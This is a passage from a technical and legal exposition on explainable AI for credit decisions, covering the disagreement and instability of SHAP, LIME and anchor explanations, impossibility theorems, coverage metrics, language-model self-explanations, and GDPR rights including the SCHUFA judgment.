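Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies who used post-hoc explanations at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They cared more about whether the top features, their order and their signs matched than about the exact values, which 24 thought were not directly comparable across methods. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

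The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, while rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. The researchers compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an input changes. They used enough samples that little of the disagreement should come from noise.

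On a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that they tended to order the features in opposite ways. Feature agreement was higher, partly because the comparison used the top five of only seven features, and any two such lists must share at least three. Disagreement was stronger on German Credit, a dataset with 20 features. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both worked with patches of pixels, but two gradient methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, had a correlation of 0.001 on individual pixels.

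On the tabular data, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input. Integrated Gradients agreed with a method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. The two pairs disagreed strongly with each other, probably because the first measures sensitivity to small changes, while the second also accounts for the size of the feature's value.

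So disagreement between two methods does not show that either is wrong. LIME alone gave three different sets of weights for A, each correct for its neighbourhood. Agreement is only weak evidence that the methods are right, because a developer can produce it deliberately. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) introduces a training setting that lets developers control how much explanations of a model disagree. In practice, people have no good way to choose between conflicting explanations. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners such conflicts, in 86% of responses the practitioners either used arbitrary rules of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

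### Variation between runs of SHAP

A single method can also give different explanations of the same prediction. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the model, the case and the prediction fixed and ran SHAP five times, each time with a new baseline of 100 cases, the sample size that SHAP's own tutorials commonly use. The five runs gave ten pairs of explanations to compare for each case. They did this for five types of model on four datasets.

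The top three features changed most often with the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. They differed in 24% of pairs on census income data, 28% on German Credit, 30% on medical data about diabetes, and 49% on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers. The top feature differed in 43% of pairs on Give Me Some Credit, compared with 4% on German Credit.

The reasons given in a refusal letter could depend on which run the lender used. For one German Credit applicant, whom the model rated a bad risk with a probability of 94%, the top three features in one run were the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another they were savings, the state of the checking account and credit history. This applicant is an extreme case. The median applicant in that dataset had three features that made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

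The instability is easy to miss in the size of the changes in SHAP values, because virtually no pair of runs exceeded the study's benchmark for a large difference. But when several features have similar SHAP values, a small shift can reorder them, and people mostly pay attention to the order.

With a larger baseline of 1,600 cases, the 49% on Give Me Some Credit fell to 19%. But the computation is slow. A single run over 9,000 borrowers with only 100 baseline cases took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. A lender could instead fix the random seed so that every rerun gave the same result, but the applicant's letter would still depend on one arbitrary draw.

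Another option is k-means, which condenses the training data into a small set of representative cases. It made the runs much more consistent. But for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-data result in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random samples. Hwang and colleagues note that a condensed baseline defines a different target, so this is not strictly an error. However, a lender that chose k-means for its stability would no longer be estimating the attributions it originally wanted.

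These figures come from general-purpose versions of SHAP, which the researchers used even for tree models. TreeSHAP with a fixed baseline would not have this noise.

Retraining the model is a separate source of variation that better computation cannot remove. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that they carry overlapping information. The proof was checked in the language Lean. Suppose two equally good models exist, one relying more on income and the other on monthly spending, which closely tracks income. A ranking faithful to both models must put income first for one and spending first for the other, so it is not stable. A stable ranking must either misdescribe one of the models or leave the two features unranked. This matters more to a lender that retrains every quarter and compares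 its reasons over time than to a refused applicant, who needs the ranking for the model used in their decision.

### What exact values leave open

Even without noise, it would be unclear what an attribution reveals about the model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the whole gap between the model's prediction and the baseline prediction, which is Shapley's efficiency condition. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP has both properties.

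A person cannot learn from a SHAP value whether the model's estimate of their risk would rise or fall if their income went up slightly. For any SHAP value, there is a model that produces it in which the risk rises, and another in which the risk falls. One can construct either model by choosing how it behaves near the person's income, then adjusting the function at more distant incomes until the average output gives the required value. This is possible because SHAP compares the person with a baseline, so the model's behaviour at distant incomes can offset its behaviour nearby.

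Any procedure for guessing "rises" or "falls" from the attribution alone has two success rates, one for each kind of model. In the worst case these satisfy

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

so they add up to no more than 1, which a coin toss also achieves. The theorem requires continuous features and a class of models flexible enough to bend where necessary. Neural networks usually qualify, and linear models do not.

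Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that real models behave better than this worst case. They first considered the very simple models $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. At $x=1$, with a suitable baseline, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction of change at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and tried to predict from the attributions whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. Predictions from SHAP were about as accurate as guessing. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tabular data, but not on images.

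The researchers established the right answers by changing one feature in small steps and running the model each time. They recommend this approach to anyone with a specific question and access to the model. They also criticise a clinical-trials study that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patient survival. The values alone do not support that conclusion, though it may be true.

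Huang and Marques-Silva raise a different objection in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), where they prove that Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. They call a feature relevant to a decision if it appears in at least one rule that guarantees the decision and has no unnecessary conditions. All three of A's features are relevant because two such rules guarantee A's refusal: high debt with low income, and high debt with a short history.

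A small change to the example lender produces this. Suppose the lender also considers time in employment, and refuses anyone who has high debt and at least one of the other three marks. All 16 combinations are equally common. An applicant has high debt but a good income, a long history and a steady job, so the lender approves. The three good features guarantee approval whatever the debt, so debt is irrelevant. Yet debt has a SHAP value of 0.266, the largest in absolute terms, while the other three features have −0.234 each.

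A defender of SHAP can reply that high debt did push towards refusal, as the positive sign indicates, but that the other features outweighed it. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), which gives a similar example with a decision tree, rejects this defence because the feature plays no role in setting or changing the prediction. Both sides have a point. SHAP averages over situations in which some of the applicant's features are unknown, where the debt matters a great deal, whereas relevance is judged with all of them known.

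*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of exactly zero, a result that is harder to defend. This happens when the feature's positive and negative contributions cancel out. These proofs establish that such models exist, but not how common they are among the models lenders use.

### What an explanation rules out

An attribution that doesn't answer these questions might still reveal something else about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests only whether an explanation supports any conclusion at all about the model's outputs for other people.

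They start with what the recipient already knows, expressed as a set $\mathcal{F}$ of models that the lender might be using. Learning the output $f(x_0)$ for the recipient's own case $x_0$ narrows this set, and learning the explanation $\mathcal{E}(f,x_0)$ may narrow it further:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal{F}: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}: \mathcal{E}(g,x_0)=\mathcal{E}(f,x_0)\}$$

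Now draw a random sample $S$ of other cases. Each model gives a list of outputs for them, and $\mathcal{F}|_S$ stands for all the lists that models in $\mathcal{F}$ can give. The explanation is informative if, for a large enough sample,

$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0$$

There must be some chance of drawing a sample for which the explanation rules out a list of outputs that was possible before. Faithfulness alone does not ensure this. For example, "The lender refused you because its output was 1" is perfectly faithful but rules out no such list.

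The original lender's three features, with two levels each, allow 256 different rules, of which 128 refuse A. Suppose A knows that the lender uses one of these rules and that all eight combinations of feature levels are equally common. The last column counts only monotonic rules, in which a mark against an applicant never helps them.

| What A learns | Rules still possible | Monotonic rules still possible |
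|---|---|---|
| The refusal | 128 | 19 |
| The refusal, and that lower debt alone would have meant approval | 64 | 5 |
| The refusal, and that debt has the highest SHAP value | 28 | 3 |
| The refusal and all three SHAP values | 1 | 1 |

The three SHAP values identify the lender's rule exactly, but only because A already knows so much about what kind of rule it is.

### Deep trees and shallow trees

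Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is completely uninformative when the features vary continuously and the model could be a decision tree of any depth. SHAP keeps some of A's features and fills in the rest, so A's SHAP values depend only on the average output and the outputs for people who share at least one exact feature value with A. A randomly chosen applicant will almost certainly share none, since even a very similar income will differ by a few pence.

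A deep enough tree can put a tiny box around each of the other applicants in the sample and produce any output inside it, without changing the outputs for anyone who shares a feature value with A. The boxes shift the average output slightly, but another change elsewhere in the tree can restore it. The new tree then produces the same decision and the same SHAP values for A, whatever it outputs for the other applicants.

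Explaining more decisions does not help, because the same construction works for any finite number of explanations. It also works for additive models whose components are trees of unlimited depth, which is more surprising because SHAP recovers each component's contribution exactly in additive models.

Limiting the tree's depth changes the result. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves, so it can produce at most that many different outputs. The average output can also be calculated from SHAP values. A's add up to 0.625, for example, so the average must be 1 − 0.625, or 0.375. Some samples of other applicants would use up every leaf, leaving none to adjust the average. The tree then cannot treat those applicants in a certain way and still have the right average, so the explanation rules out that treatment.

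A similar division applies to counterfactuals. If a counterfactual is guaranteed to be the closest, it is informative even for deep trees, because everyone closer to the applicant must receive the same decision as the applicant. Practical search programs usually cannot give this guarantee. Without it, the counterfactual shows only the decision at a single point, and a deep tree could decide differently at a point right next to it.

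### What a lender could disclose

The negative result assumes continuous features and a recipient who knows nothing about the model's complexity. Real credit files contain ages in whole years, yes-or-no answers and rounded incomes, so applicants share values. Günther and colleagues show that SHAP is informative for models that are constant within each cell of a known grid, provided applicants can fall in every cell. This may be of little practical help, because their proof uses a sample with someone in every other cell, which is infeasible with thirty yes-or-no features. If two features always move together, SHAP can become uninformative even on a small grid, because SHAP values then depend on the model's outputs for combinations of features that no applicant has.

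The recipient's ignorance is easier to remedy, since a lender could disclose the model's maximum depth. This would make SHAP informative for a single shallow tree, but would help much less with an ensemble. A sum of 1,000 trees, each six levels deep, is equivalent to a single tree up to 6,000 levels deep, and that limit is far too loose for an applicant to draw any conclusion from it.

A monotonic constraint would be more useful to disclose. It guarantees, for example, that more debt never improves an applicant's result. In the table, it cuts the number of possible rules from 128 to 19 before A receives any explanation. It also makes a counterfactual more informative. If the lender would have approved A with debts of £5,000, it would also approve anyone who owes no more than that and is at least as good as A in every other respect.

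The constraint can also prevent misleading zeros. Suppose everyone in the baseline has less debt than A. Under the constraint, A's debt can then never contribute negatively, so no negative contribution can cancel a positive one. If the SHAP value for debt is zero, cutting A's debt to any level in the baseline would not have changed the output.

However, the sizes and rankings of the values remain hard to interpret. The example lender's rule is already monotonic, yet A's income has a positive value even though a higher income alone would change nothing. The four-feature rule is also monotonic, and an irrelevant debt still gets the largest value. Much of the benefit also comes from the constraint itself, because someone who knows that a higher income can never hurt doesn't need an attribution to know which direction to change it.

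Lenders could also state how stable an explanation is. Günther and colleagues prove that if the recipient also learns how fast the explanation can change within a given distance of their case, gradients become informative even for a class of models where they otherwise are not. But an informative explanation may still be of little use, because the definition of "informative" requires only that the explanation exclude something. It does not measure how much the explanation excludes or provide a method for working out what it excludes.

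### Developers can check

Attributions can still be useful to developers. Günther and colleagues accept them as heuristics for debugging and exploring data. So do Afroogh and colleagues, who otherwise want the field to move away from explaining black boxes to users. An odd attribution suggests where to look, and the developer can then change the feature and rerun the model, or search the training data. Attributions can therefore help even though, by the theorem about multiple explanations, a million SHAP values are not enough to deduce how the model will treat the next applicant.

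In the "Posting" example, LIME drew attention to the word, but a count in the training data established the problem. If LIME had pointed to the wrong word, the same check would have exposed the mistake. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations this way, as signals to use alongside other tests.

The theorem also concerns what a recipient can conclude with certainty. Some deep tree could treat the next applicant differently, but the trees that lenders train might rarely do so. Günther and colleagues leave probabilistic conclusions to future research. A developer can test on fresh data how often a conclusion drawn from attributions holds for a particular model. A refused applicant cannot run the model, and may discover that an attribution was misleading only after being refused again.

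## How much of a system's behaviour is explained

An explanation can be true and still account for only a small part of a system's behaviour. "The lender refuses anyone with high debt and a low income" is exactly true of the example lender, but it applies to only a quarter of applicants. Coverage is a fraction, so a company's claim of "100% explanation coverage" can't be interpreted unless the company states what the percentage is of. It could mean that every decision comes with an explanation, that each explanation gives all the reasons, or something else.

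| Kind of coverage | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Rule coverage | Cases that meet the rule's conditions | All cases |
| Coverage by a set of rules | Cases that meet the conditions of at least one rule | All cases |
| Feature coverage | Importance of the features that appear in a few chosen explanations | Importance of all features |
| Completeness | Reasons the explanation gives | Reasons the model had |
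| Predictive gain | Net number of wrong predictions about the model that the explanation corrects | Wrong predictions made without the explanation |
| Question coverage | Questions the explanation answers | Questions on a chosen list |
| Decision coverage | Decisions whose explanation passes stated tests | All decisions |

### Anchors

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), a later paper by the inventors of LIME, proposed a method that makes coverage explicit. It explains a decision with an if-then rule that applies to the person's case and almost always leads the model to the same decision, whatever the person's other features. For a model that predicted which LendingClub loans would go bad, one anchor was a FICO score (a common US credit score) of 649 or lower, which was almost always enough on its own for the model to predict a bad loan.

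For a rule $R$, a model $f$ and a person's case $x$,

$$\mathrm{cov}(R)=\Pr_{z\sim D}\bigl[R(z)=1\bigr],\qquad \mathrm{prec}(R)=\Pr_{z\sim D}\bigl[f(z)=f(x)\mid R(z)=1\bigr]$$

where $D$ is a distribution of other cases $z$, and $R(z)=1$ means that $z$ meets all the rule's conditions. Coverage is the share of cases that meet the conditions. Precision is the share of those covered cases that get the same decision as the person. A rule is an anchor if its precision reaches a threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. Among the anchors for a case, the program looks for the one with the highest coverage.

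There are too many possible rules to check every one, so the program builds rules one condition at a time. It starts with an empty rule, which covers everyone, and tries adding each condition that the person meets. It estimates the precision of each new rule by running the model on sampled cases, and uses most of its samples on the rules that could still be among the best. It keeps the ten best candidates at each step, so that one bad early choice does not determine the result.

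The example lender has so few combinations that all of A's rules fit in a table.

| Rule for applicant A | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 100% | 0.375 |
| Low income | 50% | 0.5 |
| Short history | 50% | 0.5 |
| High debt | 50% | 0.75 |
| Low income and short history | 25% | 0.5 |
| High debt and low income | 25% | 1 |
| High debt and short history | 25% | 1 |
| All three | 12.5% | 1 |

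With a threshold of 0.95, A has two equally good anchors, and the program reports only one of them. If it reports "high debt and low income", A learns nothing about the short history. With a threshold of 0.7, the program would report "high debt" alone. This rule would cover twice as many people but be wrong for a quarter of them, namely those with a good income and a long history.

A rule's coverage can depend as much on which applicants are counted as on the rule itself. The rule "high debt and low income" covers 25% of all applicants but 67% of refused ones. If only one applicant in ten had high debt, and half of those had a low income, the same rule would cover 5% of all applicants, even if the lender's model stayed the same.

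On real data, a single anchor usually applies to few cases. Ribeiro and colleagues trained three types of model on each of three datasets and tested the anchors on fresh cases. Average precision was at least 93% for every combination of model and dataset. Average coverage was 17–29% for LendingClub loans, 8–11% for census income data and 1–7% for data on whether released prisoners were rearrested. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) reports that anchors had relatively high coverage for decision trees and random forests, but not for LightGBM, a more complex type of tree ensemble. Rules from the paper's own method covered more of the LightGBM cases, but their precision was mostly between 80% and 90%.

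Low coverage may be acceptable if readers know where a rule stops. LIME explanations do not show where their weights stop applying. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students who had studied machine learning to predict a model's output for new cases, with "I don't know" as an option. On the census data, students who had seen one LIME explanation answered in 89% of cases and were right in 68% of those. After one anchor, they answered in 43% of cases and were right every time. But after a second explanation, students using LIME answered more of the census cases than those using anchors and were slightly more accurate, at 90% against 87%. On the rearrest data, students were 96% accurate after two anchors and 73% accurate after two LIME explanations.

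People close to a model's decision threshold tend to get the narrowest rules. In one census example, the model put the probability that a man earned more than $50,000 at 57%, and his anchor included nine of his twelve features. He would learn little from such a rule except that almost any change could alter the decision. Applicants who narrowly miss getting a loan have the most to gain from knowing what to change, so average coverage overstates how useful anchors are to them.

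High precision also does not guarantee what will happen to the next applicant. Günther and colleagues prove that anchors, like SHAP values, are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and informative for shallow ones. A precision of 0.95 allows exceptions in 5% of the covered cases, and with a deep enough tree, the next applicants could all be among those exceptions. For text, the software may not calculate coverage at all. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the default version looks for the shortest rule instead, because coverage can take a lot of computation and shorter rules tend to cover more cases.

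### Several rules together

A set of rules can describe much more of a system than one rule can. The lender's two refusal rules are "high debt and low income" and "high debt and short history". Together with a third rule, "no high debt, approve", they cover seven of the eight combinations, or 87.5% of applicants, including every refusal. They don't cover applicants with high debt, a higher income and a long history. The lender approves these applicants, but someone who has only the three rules cannot know that.

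A fourth rule, "higher income and long history, approve", covers the remaining applicants. The rules' individual coverage figures add up to 125% because some applicants meet the conditions of more than one rule.

A worse set can also reach 87.5%. If the fourth rule replaces "high debt and short history, refuse", the set still covers seven combinations, but only two of the three refused ones. The overall percentage is identical, so someone who wants to know why people get refused should ask for coverage of refusals.

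Ribeiro and colleagues choose which anchors to show with a procedure called submodular pick. It starts with the anchor that covers the most cases, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most remaining cases. "Submodular" refers to diminishing returns, which means that an anchor never adds more coverage to a set than to a smaller set within it. Because of this, the procedure reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. For a tree ensemble trained on the rearrest data, a randomly chosen anchor covered 4.8% of cases on average, while ten anchors chosen this way covered about 50%, leaving the other half without an anchor.

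*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) applies a similar measure to image models. Among the images that show the behaviour under study, it measures the share that the best $K$ explanations account for. Ten or fewer explanations could cover all the images, although many explanations applied to only a few. When the set of images mixed several behaviours, the share covered by a single explanation fell significantly.

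The original submodular pick, in the 2016 LIME paper, counts features instead of cases. It rates each feature's importance by its weights across many LIME explanations, then picks a few cases whose explanations together include the most important features. This helps a developer who has time to read only a few explanations. But A's LIME explanation lists all three of the lender's features, so one case is enough for 100% feature coverage. A reader would know which features the lender uses but not how it treats the other seven combinations.

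### The share of the model's reasons

Completeness here means the share of the reasons for a model's decision that an explanation includes. Bilodeau and colleagues use the word differently when they describe SHAP as complete. Calculating this share requires deciding what counts as one reason.

Suppose A's letter cites only high debt. Its completeness is 33% if we count relevant features, because it cites one of three. It is 73% if we use SHAP values, because debt accounts for 0.458 of the 0.625 gap. It is zero if we count the two combinations of features that lead to a refusal, because high debt alone is not one of them.

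SHAP percentages also go wrong when features pull in opposite directions. The applicant with high debt, a low income and a long history has values of 0.417, 0.292 and −0.083. Debt and income together account for 113% of the gap. Ignoring the minus sign lowers the figure to 89%, which looks more sensible but is no longer a share of the gap.

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) defines completeness as covering the model's full rationale without omitting relevant factors. It rates methods for completeness from 1 to 5, as one input to a compliance score. LIME gets 2, SHAP and anchors get 3, and RuleFit, which combines rules from several decision trees, gets 4. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and the researchers changed all of them after reviewing the literature. They describe the results as meaningful only for comparing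 the methods in their study, so a 3 does not mean that SHAP identifies 60% of the factors behind a model's output. Calculating a real percentage would require a full list of those factors, which would make the explanation largely unnecessary.

### Predicting what the model will do

One way around this problem is to measure how well people can predict the model's output. If an explanation conveys some of the reasons for an output, a reader should be better at predicting what the model will produce in similar cases. Much recent work of this kind is on language models, which can write explanations of their own answers.

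Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 language models descriptions of people and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Other models then predicted each model's answer for a similar person, with and without its explanation of the first answer. The measure, called normalized simulatability gain, is

$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

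where $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the share of correct predictions. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, it closes 9 of the 30 missing percentage points, a gain of 30%.

The 18 models' explanations achieved gains of 11–37%, measured as a share of the errors that predictors made without an explanation. Accuracy itself rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, and the gains are not the share of the models' behaviour that the explanations accounted for. Depending on the model, all five predictors gave the wrong answer after reading 5–15% of the explanations. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was avoiding active intervention. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

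The gain also depends on how the test is set up. Mayne and colleagues used real records that differed from the original in at most two features, so their result describes the model's behaviour on cases similar to the original. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations helped both people and language models predict a model's behaviour, but how much they helped depended on how the researchers altered the cases and who made the predictions.

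Results are less encouraging for tools that read a language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched conversations, most of them real, for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompts to find its cause. For example, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers' software renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

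They then asked an AI agent to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. The agent predicted no better with any of the three activation-reading tools they tested than it did from reading the conversation alone. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests where researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. The tools' output usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The output of one tool, a natural-language autoencoder, explicitly stated a cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

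Natural-language autoencoders describe an activation in words and then try to reconstruct it from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) uses a percentage for this too, the fraction of variance explained:

$$1-\frac{\mathrm{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathrm{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $\hat h$ its reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average activation. The denominator is the variation in the model's activations, so a high figure would not mean that the descriptions explain a similar share of the model's behaviour.

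### Questions answered

An explanation can also be incomplete because it answers only one kind of question. A counterfactual explanation, for example, answers what would have changed the decision but not how often the system is wrong. In *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*, Sovrano and Vitali (2021) propose scoring a text by how well it answers a standard set of questions about its subject. They draw on the philosopher Peter Achinstein, who treats explaining as answering questions in order to produce understanding.

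Their measure, the degree of explainability, takes a list $T$ of topics that the text should explain and a list $Q$ of question types, such as why, how, what if and who. Software splits the text into short statements and uses a language model to estimate how relevant each is as an answer. It then adds up the relevance of the statements for each topic and question type, giving $P_{t,q}$, and averages:

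$$\text{average degree of explainability}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}P_{t,q}$$

A single sentence attributing angina to a lack of oxygen in part of the heart scores 0.29 for six topics related to heart disease. It scores 0.57 on "why" and "how", and zero on "who" and "when". A sentence about having a journal article accepted scores zero overall. The score adds up relevance over many statements, so it is not strictly a percentage of questions answered. It also differs from the share of a model card's fields that a developer has filled in, since a completed field may not answer any question.

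Sovrano and Vitali tested the measure on a healthcare system and a finance system in two user studies with more than 190 participants. The results supported their claim that higher scores mean greater explainability. But the measure assumes that the information is correct, so a letter that attributes A's refusal to the wrong feature could score as well as an accurate one. The average also gives every question type the same weight, although a refused applicant probably cares more about "why" than "when".

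### Decisions with an explanation that passes

A lender also needs to know how many of its letters contain a usable explanation. Decision coverage is the share of live decisions whose explanation passes tests the lender has stated.

Suppose a lender makes 10,000 decisions and attaches a LIME output to each. In 7,200 cases, LIME's surrogate passes a test of how closely it fits the lender's model. In 6,300 of those, a rerun also gives the same main reasons. Coverage is 100% if every output counts as an explanation, 72% with the fit test and 63% with both tests. The lender could truthfully advertise any of these figures, so a coverage percentage is useful only if the lender also states the tests and their pass marks.

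A lender could also raise its coverage without improving its explanations. Narrowing LIME's neighbourhood would help more explanations pass the fit test, but each would describe less of the model.

### Withholding or improving the rest

Raising the pass mark improves the average quality of the remaining explanations but leaves more decisions without an acceptable one. The lender in the example must still deal with the other 3,700, perhaps by withholding the model's decisions and having a person decide.

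*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) presents REX, a system that withholds both the prediction and the explanation when the explanation's estimated quality falls below a threshold. REX estimates quality from the attributions and from measures of faithfulness and stability. A lender could set the threshold according to how many withheld cases its staff have time to handle.

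A confident prediction can have a poor explanation, so withholding the predictions that a model is least sure of may not remove the poor explanations. Stradiotti and colleagues had five people rate each of 1,050 SHAP explanations from a model that estimates the chance of a football shot becoming a goal. They measured how often a method ranked a good explanation above a poor one, where guessing would score 0.5. The model's confidence scored 0.46 and REX scored 0.64. On a sleep dataset with partly simulated ratings, confidence scored 0.24, so more confident predictions tended to have worse explanations.

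REX's score of 0.64 is better than guessing, but a filter with that score would still let through many poor explanations. The football ratings also measure plausibility, meaning whether people agree with an explanation. A filter trained on such ratings could therefore remove faithful explanations like the one that highlighted "Posting".

The lender could instead spend more computing time on the poor explanations. Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, start with a fast model that predicts SHAP values in a single step. To find the cases where its predictions are likely to be poor, they either train several copies with different random seeds and measure how much they disagree, or train another model to predict the error. Those cases then get a weighted mix of the fast explanation and a slower one based on sampling:

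$$\lambda\,\phi_{\text{fast}}+(1-\lambda)\,\phi_{\text{sampled}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ depends on how uncertain the fast explanation is. The mix can be more accurate than either part alone.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues define coverage as the share of cases that keep the fast explanation, so every case still gets an explanation at 50% coverage. On census income data, the fast explanations had an average squared error of 0.014 over all cases, but less than 0.003 over the half that the method ranked most reliable. On Yelp reviews, the error fell from 0.11 to 0.07. They measure error against SHAP values that take far more computation, so their method reduces the computation needed to approximate SHAP values but does not make those values more informative.

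### Who is left out

Overall coverage can be much higher than coverage for a particular group. In the invented example, suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants have very little credit history, and that only 200 of their explanations pass both tests. Among the other 9,000 applicants, 6,100 explanations pass. Coverage is 20% for the first group and 68% for everyone else, though the lender reports 63% overall. If the lender withholds every decision whose explanation fails, applicants with little credit history will wait for a human decision far more often than others.

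*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that withholding low-confidence predictions affects small subgroups unevenly, and that researchers usually check fairness only for broad groups. Withholding poor explanations could have the same uneven effect. A lender should therefore report coverage by group, both for all decisions and for loan refusals alone.

The AI Act, the GDPR and Regulation B set no minimum percentage for any of these kinds of coverage, though a technical standard or a regulator's guidance could. A percentage would also be poorly suited to a duty owed to individuals. If one of the 3,700 applicants whose explanation failed is legally entitled to reasons, the lender still owes that person reasons, even though the other 6,300 explanations passed.

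## The European right to meaningful information about an automated decision

The GDPR gives rights to people whose personal data an organisation uses. Under the regulation, the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, such as a lender that runs applicant A's file through its own model.

### What the GDPR provides

Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal effect on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. A controller may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the controller relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

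Article 15(1)(h) lets the person ask whether the controller makes decisions of this kind and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to supply the same information without being asked, whether the data come from the person or from elsewhere.

None of these articles mentions an explanation of a particular decision, but Recital 71 includes the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment" among the safeguards a person should have. Recitals state the reasons for a law, and courts use them to interpret its articles, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself.

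In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of a decision. The legislators had put the explanation in Recital 71 and left it out of the binding list of safeguards in Article 22. Articles 13 and 14 apply before any decision is made, so "the logic involved" could only mean how the system works in general. Article 15 uses the same words and, on this view, means the same thing.

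Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, so Articles 13 to 15 do amount to a right to explanation. They also doubted that explaining the system could be separated from explaining a decision. A model normally gives the same output for the same input, so someone who understands the system and knows their own data can work out the result. An applicant could do this with the example lender's scorecard, but not with a model that has a thousand trees.

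Other lawyers started from the right to contest a decision. Mostowy (2020), in *Explaining Opaque AI Decisions, Legally*, derived a right to an individual explanation from it. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, also treat an explanation as a prerequisite for contesting, and note that France and Hungary wrote an explicit right to an explanation into national law.

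### When a score counts as the decision

Many lenders buy scores from credit agencies. The agency can then say it only supplied a number, and the lender can say it doesn't know how the agency calculated that number.

Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* summarises the leading case. A lender in Germany refused credit to a consumer because of a score from the agency SCHUFA, and the consumer asked for information about the logic behind the score. According to National Law Review's *CJEU rules GDPR prohibition automated decision making applies credit scoring*, SCHUFA argued that scoring is not decision-making because any harm comes from the independent decision of whoever uses the score.

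The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) disagreed. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, it held that the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the agency would owe people no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender generally could not give one because it lacked the information.

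The judgment does not define "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low, so it was fairly clear that they relied strongly on it. This is less clear for a lender that weighs a bought score against recent payslips and a conversation with the applicant.

A lender cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) cites guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities that require human involvement to be more than a token review.

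### A phone contract for €10 a month

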